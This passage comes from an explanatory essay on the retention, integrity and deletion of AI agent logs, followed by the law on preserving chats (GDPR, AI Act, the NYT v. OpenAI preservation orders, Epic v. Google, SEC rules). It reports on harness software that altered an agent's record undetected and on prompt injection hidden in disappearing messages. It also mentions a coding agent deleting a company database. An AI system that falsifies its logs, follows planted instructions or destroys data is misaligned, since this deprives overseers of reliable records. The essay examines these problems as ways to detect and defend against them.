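|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancelled the booking | 52 | 7 × 10 + 52 = 122 | 22 |
| 2 | Read two emails, with their text | 17 | 7 × 22 + 17 = 171 | 71 |
| 3 | Paid the invoice | 88 | 7 × 71 + 88 = 585 | 85 |

If the woman asks the company to erase the emails, the company destroys the key to record 2. The number 17 stays in the log, but nobody can turn it back into text. An auditor who repeats the calculations still gets 22, 71 and 85, and can read records 1 and 3 with their keys.

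If the company had instead changed 17 to 18, the last two fingerprints would have been 72 and 92. If it had removed record 2, the payment's fingerprint would have been 42. In either case, an auditor who had noted the original 85 would know something was wrong.

The auditor needs to have obtained that 85 before the change and kept it somewhere the company can't reach. Otherwise the company could replace a record, recalculate everything after it, and present a new chain that looks intact. Kodathala (2026) acknowledges this limit in *aiAuthZ*, which describes a system that checks agents' tool calls before they run. The end of a chain is also vulnerable because no later record depends on it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a test log, checking the chain alone revealed the change at every position except the last.

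They close both gaps by grouping records into batches and regularly publishing a fingerprint, but none of the log's content, on a public blockchain. They estimate this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheaper type of blockchain. Two companies that trust each other's choice of auditor could give the auditor the fingerprint instead of publishing it.

Separate keys also allow an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand to receive only the keys to those three. The woman's bank could check the disputed payment without reading about her dizziness. But this works only while the company cooperates, because a court that obtained the key to a whole batch could open everything in it.

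Kodathala's system deletes the encrypted text once a retention period ends and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain survives because it links fingerprints of the content. But a fingerprint of short, readable text can reveal the text. Someone who suspects that an entry reads "oncology, Thursday" can compute that phrase's fingerprint and check whether it matches. *Mandato* (2026) proposes storing sensitive details as commitments that the company can open later. If each commitment includes a secret random number, as in message franking, guessing doesn't work without the number.

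### What the chain leaves exposed

A hash chain protects a record only after it has been written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on the harness, the software that runs an agent and usually writes its log. They made one harness falsify its own record in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

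Software can also leave things out of a log when no one intends to deceive. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, saved records with missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model requested several actions at once, for example, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving a log that looked complete.

They found the gaps by keeping a separate log, outside the harness, of the traffic between the harness and the model. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

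This is encouraging for the plan to keep only actions, because the clinic and the bank already have independent records of what the agent did. The conversation has no independent record unless the model's provider or someone else keeps a copy, which the user wanted to avoid.

Destroying a key also achieves nothing if another copy survives in a backup or with an auditor who once received it. A company could easily make a similar mistake with the Flight Recorder, whose software generates each record's key from a batch key. If the company deletes only the record's key, it can generate that key again. To erase the record, it also has to deal with the batch key, without losing the records it still needs.

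Anything the company leaves unencrypted stays readable for as long as the chain exists. The Flight Recorder leaves the tool's name and the time unencrypted. If a designer had also left the word "oncology" unencrypted, the company couldn't remove it without breaking the chain. The choice of which fields to encrypt is therefore nearly permanent, and the company has to make it before anyone knows which details will be embarrassing.

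### Removing the names first

A company could avoid some of this by removing personal details before storing anything, as AWS recommends. How well this works depends heavily on the text.

Redaction works very well in an easy test. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran several redaction tools on 100 short, invented résumés. Simple pattern matching caught 88.9% of the personal details. It found every phone number and email address but missed all 100 references' names, because an unknown name doesn't follow a pattern. Presidio, Microsoft's free redaction tool, caught everything after the researchers added some rules of their own.

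Real documents are much harder. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested redaction on 1,067 police reports from across the United States. The share of reports in which each tool missed at least one name was:

| Tool | Reports with a missed name |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
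| The researchers' own tool, bc2 | 2.1% |

The researchers had improved bc2 partly by studying its mistakes on these same reports, so its result probably overstates its accuracy. Part of the large gap between Presidio's perfect score on the résumés and the other figures comes from counting whole documents. If a tool catches 99% of names and its errors are independent, it will still miss at least one name in about 63% of documents containing 100 names (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). An agent's transcript can easily contain that many names, and one surviving name may be enough to identify the user.

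Filters can also remove medical information that doesn't identify anyone. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a general name-recognition tool combined with pattern matching found 77.3% of the identifying details in clinical notes. It also raised 7,832 false alarms, partly because it flagged medicines and diagnoses as identifying details. Such a filter could miss the woman's name and delete the name of her heart medicine, which a reviewer would need to judge the assistant's advice. One language model, DeepSeek V3.2, found 98.3% of the details but still raised 2,264 false alarms.

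Redaction may be particularly unreliable for action logs. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested it on groups of agents that pass information to one another. The redaction tool Presidio reduced leakage from 96.7% to 35.5%, and across the methods tested, the most leakage came through the arguments of tool calls. Those arguments contain the details an action log is meant to record, such as recipients, amounts and search terms.

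Removing names also leaves the rest of the account, which can still reveal information about the person. Walia and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much police reports reveal about a suspect's race. Given one report about a white suspect and one about a non-white suspect from the same county, the model correctly told them apart 82% of the time using all the available information. Without the names and descriptions that California requires prosecutors' offices to remove, its accuracy was still 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

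### Keeping the comparison

Often an investigator needs to know whether two details match, not what they are. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested whether a log could preserve only that. They built data-processing workflows with invented customers and introduced 210 faults, such as returning the wrong customer's records. A repair program then tried to fix each fault using one version of the log. With the full log it produced the right output every time. The reduced versions gave these results:

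| Version of the log | Correct output after repair, of 210 faults | Customer identified by matching names and codes, of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 225 |
| Technical details only | 115 | 0 |
| Results of comparisons, such as "owner matches request: no" | 210 | 0 |
| Consistent pseudonyms within each run | 210 | 0 |

Pattern-based redaction removed the customer's name where the repair program needed it, but left identifying codes elsewhere. A comparison or a pseudonym hid the name while keeping the useful relationship.

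The first repair program used much the same vocabulary as the comparisons, which made the repairs easier. A separately written program succeeded on 39 of 42 faults with comparisons and on all 42 with pseudonyms. These were ordinary software faults in artificial workflows, so the results don't establish that either method would reveal a planted instruction.

Hiding the names didn't make the customers anonymous, either. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever version of the log they saw. Someone who knew that the woman owed her clinic $60 might find her payment the same way. Removing certain counts from the comparison version stopped the attack, and the original program could still make its repairs.

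For her payment, the log could include the line "account matches the clinic's previous account: no". That would have pointed to the forged email without storing any of its text. But the designer has to think of the right comparison beforehand. Even careful designers at Microsoft could have failed to include "image address contains text from a confidential file" in a Copilot log. For attacks that nobody has anticipated, investigators still need the text to be kept, encrypted, for at least a while.

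### Other people's disappearing messages

So far the woman has been deciding about her own records. Suppose she also tells her sister about the illness on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and sets the message to disappear after a day. Her sister uses an agent that reads new messages to update her calendar, and the agent's transcripts last 30 days. The message disappears from both phones on time, but the agent's copy remains for another 29 days. The woman never agreed to that and may not know the agent exists.

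Signal faced a version of this problem with Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores it in a searchable database. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, withdrew it after strong criticism, and brought it back with changes. Signal objected that the new version still put anything displayed in a private messaging app at risk, and that Microsoft had given app makers no proper way to opt out (jlund, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, 2025).

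Signal therefore marked its window on Windows 11 as copyright-protected material, so that screenshots of it come out blank. This can interfere with the screen readers that some blind people use, so users can turn the setting off. Signal also warns on its *Screen Security* help page that the setting doesn't prevent someone else from taking a screenshot on their own device.

Agents make the problem worse because they need to read messages to be useful. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, called their deeper integration into devices "pretty perilous" for encrypted services, according to The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026). Encryption protects a message between two phones, but an agent on either phone can read it before encryption or after decryption. CyberInsider's *Signal President Warns AI Agents Are Making Encryption Irrelevant* cites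 a researcher who found installations of the agent Clawdbot that were exposed on the internet and linked to messaging services such as Signal.

The sender's timer should govern the copies that the agent makes automatically, but the sister should remain free to save a message on purpose. She received the message, and she could always have copied it by hand or photographed the screen. Those are deliberate acts, whereas the agent copies everything without anyone deciding that a particular message is worth keeping. Signal could pass the expiry time to the agent with the message, and the agent could encrypt its copy under a key that it destroys at that time.

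An attacker could exploit this rule by planting instructions in a message that disappears after five minutes, because the sister's own agent would then delete the evidence on schedule. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports that Whittaker considers prompt injection the most likely first way to attack encrypted messaging through an agent. A reasonable exception would keep an encrypted copy of the message for longer if the agent made a payment or sent data to someone new after reading it. But the agent may have read 50 messages before it paid, and there is no reliable way to tell which of them influenced it, so the exception would sometimes preserve all 50.

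Signal wants operating-system makers to let apps refuse such access. An agent that never sees the woman's message cannot save it or follow instructions hidden in it, but her sister would then have to update the calendar herself.

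## What the law requires to be kept and to be deleted

If the woman lived in the European Union, she could ask the company behind her sister's agent to erase its copy of her message. She couldn't legally demand the same of her sister, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers companies that handle personal data for people but not what people do in their private lives. But other laws make companies keep certain records even if users want them deleted, and a court can stop a company from deleting anything relevant to a dispute.

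### Europe's limits on storage

Article 5 of the GDPR lets a company keep data that identify a person for "no longer than is necessary" for its purposes. The law sets no number of days, so a provider that keeps chats for a month to look for abuse has to be able to explain why a week isn't enough. A provider that offers users a searchable history can argue that the purpose lasts as long as the user wants the history, but that argument weakens if the user stopped using the account five years ago.

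Article 25 comes closest to requiring disappearing chats. By default, a company may process only the data it needs for each purpose, and the article expressly applies this limit to how long the data are stored. Someone who favours deletion by default could argue that a provider does not need to keep a question after answering it. The provider would reply that the chat history is part of the service. Much depends on how the provider describes its purpose, which gives it considerable discretion.

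Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay" in several situations, for example when the company no longer needs the data or had no right to use them. The company normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs them to bring or defend a legal claim.

Suppose the woman asks everyone involved in her appointment and payment to erase the data they hold. The AI company would normally have to delete her chat. Her bank would refuse, because anti-money-laundering rules generally require it to keep payment records for five years, and the clinic would have to follow national rules on medical records. If she had threatened to sue over the assistant's advice, the AI company could keep the chats about her dizziness to defend itself, but it would have little reason to keep the ones about recipes.

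She can also use the GDPR to prevent a deletion. Under Article 18, if the company no longer needs a chat but she needs it for a legal claim, she can require the company to keep it and stop using it for anything else. This only helps while the chat exists, so she would have to realise that the advice had harmed her before the retention period ended.

### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep records, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles divide the work:

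- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs that it controls.
- **Article 26(6)** requires the deployer to keep the logs that it controls.

Both must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR sets no fixed period and allows storage to meet a legal duty, so the two laws will probably seldom conflict during those six months. A company that wants to keep identifiable logs for longer has to justify it.

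Article 12 does not require a full transcript. It lists minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the database searched, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Companies with other kinds of systems could probably meet the duty with something close to an action log and delete the conversation sooner.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three logging articles. For systems classed as high-risk because of their use, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI that serves as a safety component in products already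 under EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028.

Most consumer chatbots will remain outside the logging rules even then, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among the high-risk uses. A system does not become high-risk because many people use it or because it could do damage with a user's password.

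An assistant that cancels the woman's appointment would therefore normally fall outside the Act's logging duties. The duties would apply if her clinic used the same model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, or if an employer used an agent to rank job applicants. A company that adapts a general-purpose agent to such a use can take on the provider's duties. The Act is a poor guide to which agents need records, because these articles would probably not have required a log from the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, even though investigators would badly want one.

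### The order that stopped ChatGPT's deletions

In the United States, a lawsuit can create a duty to keep records that no general law requires. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train their models. The *Times* and other publishers also argue that ChatGPT reproduces articles in its answers. They wanted to see those answers, so in January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI stop deleting them.

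Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, at first refused a blanket order. Wang asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and pressed the company on "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

By May, Wang still didn't have a clear answer. In an *Order* of 13 May 2025, Wang told OpenAI to preserve and set apart, from then on, all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025) notes that the order covered temporary chats, answers sent through the developer service and conversations with custom GPTs. If the woman had deleted her chat that June, it would have disappeared from her screen as usual, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in a separate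 store.

Three days later, in a second *Order*, Wang refused to reconsider and explained why the deleted chats might matter. Users who had found a way to get *Times* articles through ChatGPT without paying might hear about the lawsuit and delete all their chats. If many people did this, the remaining chats would make copying look rarer than it was.

Deletion could greatly reduce the evidence a court finds. Suppose 2,000 out of a billion chats reproduce an article, and the court examines a random 2% of all chats. It should find about 40 of the 2,000. If users have deleted nine in ten of those 2,000 chats but few of the others, it would find about four. OpenAI objected that this was speculation, and that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations. Both points are fair, but nobody could test the speculation once the deleted chats were gone.

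The court could have ordered OpenAI to keep only a random sample of the deleted chats and compare it with the rest. This would have been easier on users, but the sample would have had to be large. OpenAI's expert later found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At that rate, a sample of a million chats would contain about one such output.

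On 3 June, OpenAI (2025) asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the "sweeping, unprecedented" order. The two sides settled the matter before the court reached a final decision on it. The court issued their agreement, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), on 9 October. It ended the general duty as of 26 September, when the order had been in force for 136 days.

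OpenAI could go back to deleting new chats on schedule, but it had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. So if the woman deleted her chat in June 2025 while living in Chicago, OpenAI may well still have it, but the agreement let the company delete it if she was in Lyon. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named.

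For those four and a half months, OpenAI had to keep Europeans' deleted chats too. The GDPR makes an exception to deletion when EU law or a member state's law requires a company to keep the data, but an American court order does not qualify. OpenAI could have relied on the separate exception for legal claims, but it is doubtful that it covers millions of chats from people with no connection to the case. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* in 1987 that a foreign law does not take away American courts' power to demand evidence from a company within their jurisdiction. The company may therefore have to break one law to obey the other.

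### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million chats, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a start. OpenAI later resisted handing over the whole sample. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to remove identifying details and hand over all 20 million chats, and Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* calls the demand an invasion of its users' privacy and says that the company complied because it had to. It also describes strict controls on who can view or copy the chats.

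OpenAI had used an AI tool to black out personal details, making more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at over a thousand per log and considered the resulting sample "unusable". Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs, dating from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text.

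The preservation order may not have worked as intended. In a motion for sanctions filed on 9 July 2026, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of consumer chats after the first lawsuit and kept deleting some after Wang's order. They argue that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the 20 million chats selected for the sample because it had let the originals disappear. They also say that OpenAI already held a collection of 78 million de-identified conversations while it was telling the court that its logs were very hard to search.

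These are one side's allegations, and the public copy of the motion is heavily redacted. OpenAI replied in August that it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence and that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The dispute matters to the outcome because the publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million chats at all. OpenAI could then no longer rely on its finding that only 24 of the outputs copied articles word for word.

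In November 2026, the central question of whether training on the articles was fair use under copyright law was still open, and Stein had just accepted 56 outside briefs on it, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI's normal deletion rules have applied to most users for more than a year, but chats from people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit are still evidence in it.

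### Could a court make a service start recording?

Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting records that it was already creating, whereas a service such as Meta's Incognito Chat stores none. American rules on evidence cover stored information in a party's "possession, custody, or control", so they do not cover past incognito chats, which were not stored.

Future chats are less protected, because a court may order a company to start saving them. In 2007, film studios suing TorrentSpy, a search site for downloads, wanted records of which files its visitors requested. The site didn't log these requests, but they passed through its servers' memory. A federal court in California ruled that data in memory counted as stored, and ordered the operators to start saving it, with visitors' internet addresses masked. TorrentSpy blocked American visitors instead. The ruling does not bind other courts, and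 the judges treated the facts as unusual, but it shows that keeping no logs isn't a complete defence against a demand for records.

A zero-retention service for businesses looks fairly similar, because the provider could save the text by changing a setting. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company can keep its ordinary 30-day logs longer when the law requires it. Wang's order did not cover zero-retention customers, but a judge in another case might include them.

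Making Incognito Chat keep records would be much harder. Meta would have to write and release a new version of the sealed software that copies conversations out. If the public log of versions works as Meta describes, researchers could notice the change. A judge would also have to weigh the cost and the loss of privacy against the value of the evidence. The law is still unsettled on whether a court can order a company to redesign a private product in this way. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but dropped the request before an appeals court could rule.

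When customers hold their own records, the publishers or a bereaved family might have to seek them from the customer. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI has already told the court in the *Times* case that it does not control the logs of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations. That argument would be stronger if the customer also held the only key to the records.

### Google's vanishing chats

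Companies disputed disappearing messages between employees well before AI assistants had a temporary mode. Epic Games sued Google in August 2020 over Google's app store. Google's internal chat program deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on.

Once the lawsuit began, Google had to preserve relevant messages. It told the affected employees to turn on chat history when discussing the case but left the choice to them, and many messages disappeared. In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google could easily have turned on history for all of these employees at once, and he concluded that it had meant to keep the messages out of the litigation. That December, he told the jurors that they could assume the lost messages would have been bad for Google, and they found for Epic.

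A company may delete messages on a schedule for ordinary reasons such as cost, security or privacy, as the US Supreme Court accepted in 2005 in a case about the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. The 24-hour setting therefore did not itself break the rules. But once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be before anyone files one, it has to put a legal hold on the relevant records and suspend routine deletion for them.

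Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the penalty depends on why the evidence disappeared. If a company failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and this harmed the other side, the judge can order what is needed to repair the harm. The judge can tell jurors to assume the lost evidence was unfavorable to the company, or decide the case against it, only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. The result can still vary. In the government's case about Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta declined in 2024 to punish the company over the same kind of chats, but warned that any company leaving preservation to its employees did so "at its own peril".

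In January 2024, the US Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission rewrote their standard preservation letters and demands for documents to mention disappearing messages and workplace chat tools explicitly. The agencies maintained that the duty to preserve evidence had always covered such messages, but they wanted to stop companies from claiming otherwise. They warned that failing to keep the messages could lead to charges of obstructing justice. The agencies were concerned with messages between people, but a manager who used a disappearing AI chat to help plan a price-fixing deal would be destroying much the same evidence.

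An AI provider with a billion users can always expect somebody to sue it, as the families in the wrongful-death cases have done, but that doesn't oblige it to keep everyone's chats forever. If a family complains about one user's death, the provider has to save that user's records. The *Times* case is unusual because the claim concerns how often ChatGPT copies articles across all its conversations, so almost anyone's chat could be relevant.

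A provider might also introduce disappearing chats because it fears lawsuits. If it never makes a record, Rule 37(e) may not apply, since the rule covers stored information that a company should have preserved but lost. But a provider that already keeps logs, and stops keeping them for a product after learning that it has hurt people, would face the questions that Google faced. An internal email about why the provider stopped could matter more than how the disappearing chats were designed.

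### A stockbroker's agent

Firms in some industries have to keep records even when they don't expect a dispute. Under Rule 17a-4, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires stockbroking firms to keep communications about their business for three years. Firms also have to record the terms and time of each customer's order. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or with an audit trail from which an investigator can recreate the original.

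The SEC has enforced this by imposing more than $2 billion in penalties on over 100 firms from December 2021 to 2024, largely because employees had discussed business in personal texts and apps such as WhatsApp and the firms had kept no copies. A broker who discussed a client's trades in an AI assistant's disappearing mode could also leave the firm without a record.

If an agent buys shares for a client, the firm needs the same order record as if an employee had bought them. The agent's emails to the client count as business communications. It is less clear whether a broker's private question to a chatbot, or the agent's written reasoning, counts as a communication the firm has to keep. A cautious firm would keep both. It also could not delete a record on request by destroying its encryption key until the three-year retention period was over.

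FINRA, which supervises these firms under the SEC's oversight, addressed agents in its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that agents may act without a person's approval or exceed their authority, and that their many steps can make a result hard to trace. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and decisions, monitor what agents can access, and decide which steps need a person's approval. For generative AI in general, it also mentioned storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. These suggestions are not new rules, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and records apply to AI as they do to other technology.

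### Temporary chats at work

Google and OpenAI already let employers' record-keeping prevail over an employee's choice of a temporary chat. Google Vault is a tool with which organisations retain and search their staff's data. According to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*, the same button does different things depending on whether the employer uses Vault for Gemini, Google's assistant:

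| | Employer does not use Vault for Gemini | Employer uses Vault for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chats | On by default; Gemini logs no data for them | Off by default; if the employer allows them, Gemini keeps them under its Vault rules |
| Chats the employee deletes | Gemini deletes the data | Gemini hides them from the employee but keeps them under the Vault rules |

Google shows a notice in temporary chats that administrators or Vault users might still see the activity. This is less misleading than an unexplained "temporary" label, but it only helps employees who read it.

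Eligible customers of ChatGPT Enterprise can retrieve temporary chats for 30 days through the Compliance API, which lets an organisation's own software collect its records. OpenAI applies the 30 days even if the employer has chosen a different retention period. An employer that deletes ordinary chats after a week could still read a temporary one for three weeks longer. A stockbroking firm would need to copy out any temporary business chat before the 30 days ended to keep it for three years.

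If the woman asked about her dizziness in a temporary chat at work, her employer might be able to read it. She would probably have more privacy from her employer in an ordinary chat on her own account.

### Which duty prevails

The table sets out the likely result in each situation. National laws vary, and judges have some discretion.

| Situation | Duty to keep | Duty or wish to delete | Which prevails |
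|---|---|---|---|
| A European user asks an AI company to erase a chat, with no dispute in sight | Usually none | GDPR right to erasure | Deletion |
| The same user has threatened to sue over the assistant's advice | The company may keep relevant chats for its defence; the user can also insist that it does | GDPR right to erasure | Keeping, for the relevant chats |
| An agent pays a bill from a European bank account | Money-laundering rules, generally five years | GDPR right to erasure | Keeping |
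| A company runs a high-risk AI system in the EU after the new dates | AI Act logs, at least six months | GDPR storage limit | Usually keeping for six months; after that the company needs a reason |
| A US company deletes chats on schedule and expects no lawsuit | None, unless its industry has rules | Its own retention policy | Deletion |
| A US company expects a lawsuit | Legal hold on relevant records | Its own retention policy | Keeping |
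| A US court orders a company to preserve chats | The court's order | Users' deletions and foreign privacy laws | Keeping, in the US court; the company may still face penalties abroad |
| A US stockbroker discusses business through an assistant | SEC rule, three years | The broker's choice of a temporary chat | Keeping |
| An employee uses a temporary Gemini chat where the employer has Vault rules for Gemini | The employer's Vault rules | The employee's choice of a temporary chat | Keeping |
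| Someone sues a provider whose service stores no chats | Nothing to preserve from the past | The service's design | Past chats stay gone; whether a court could order recording in future is unsettled |
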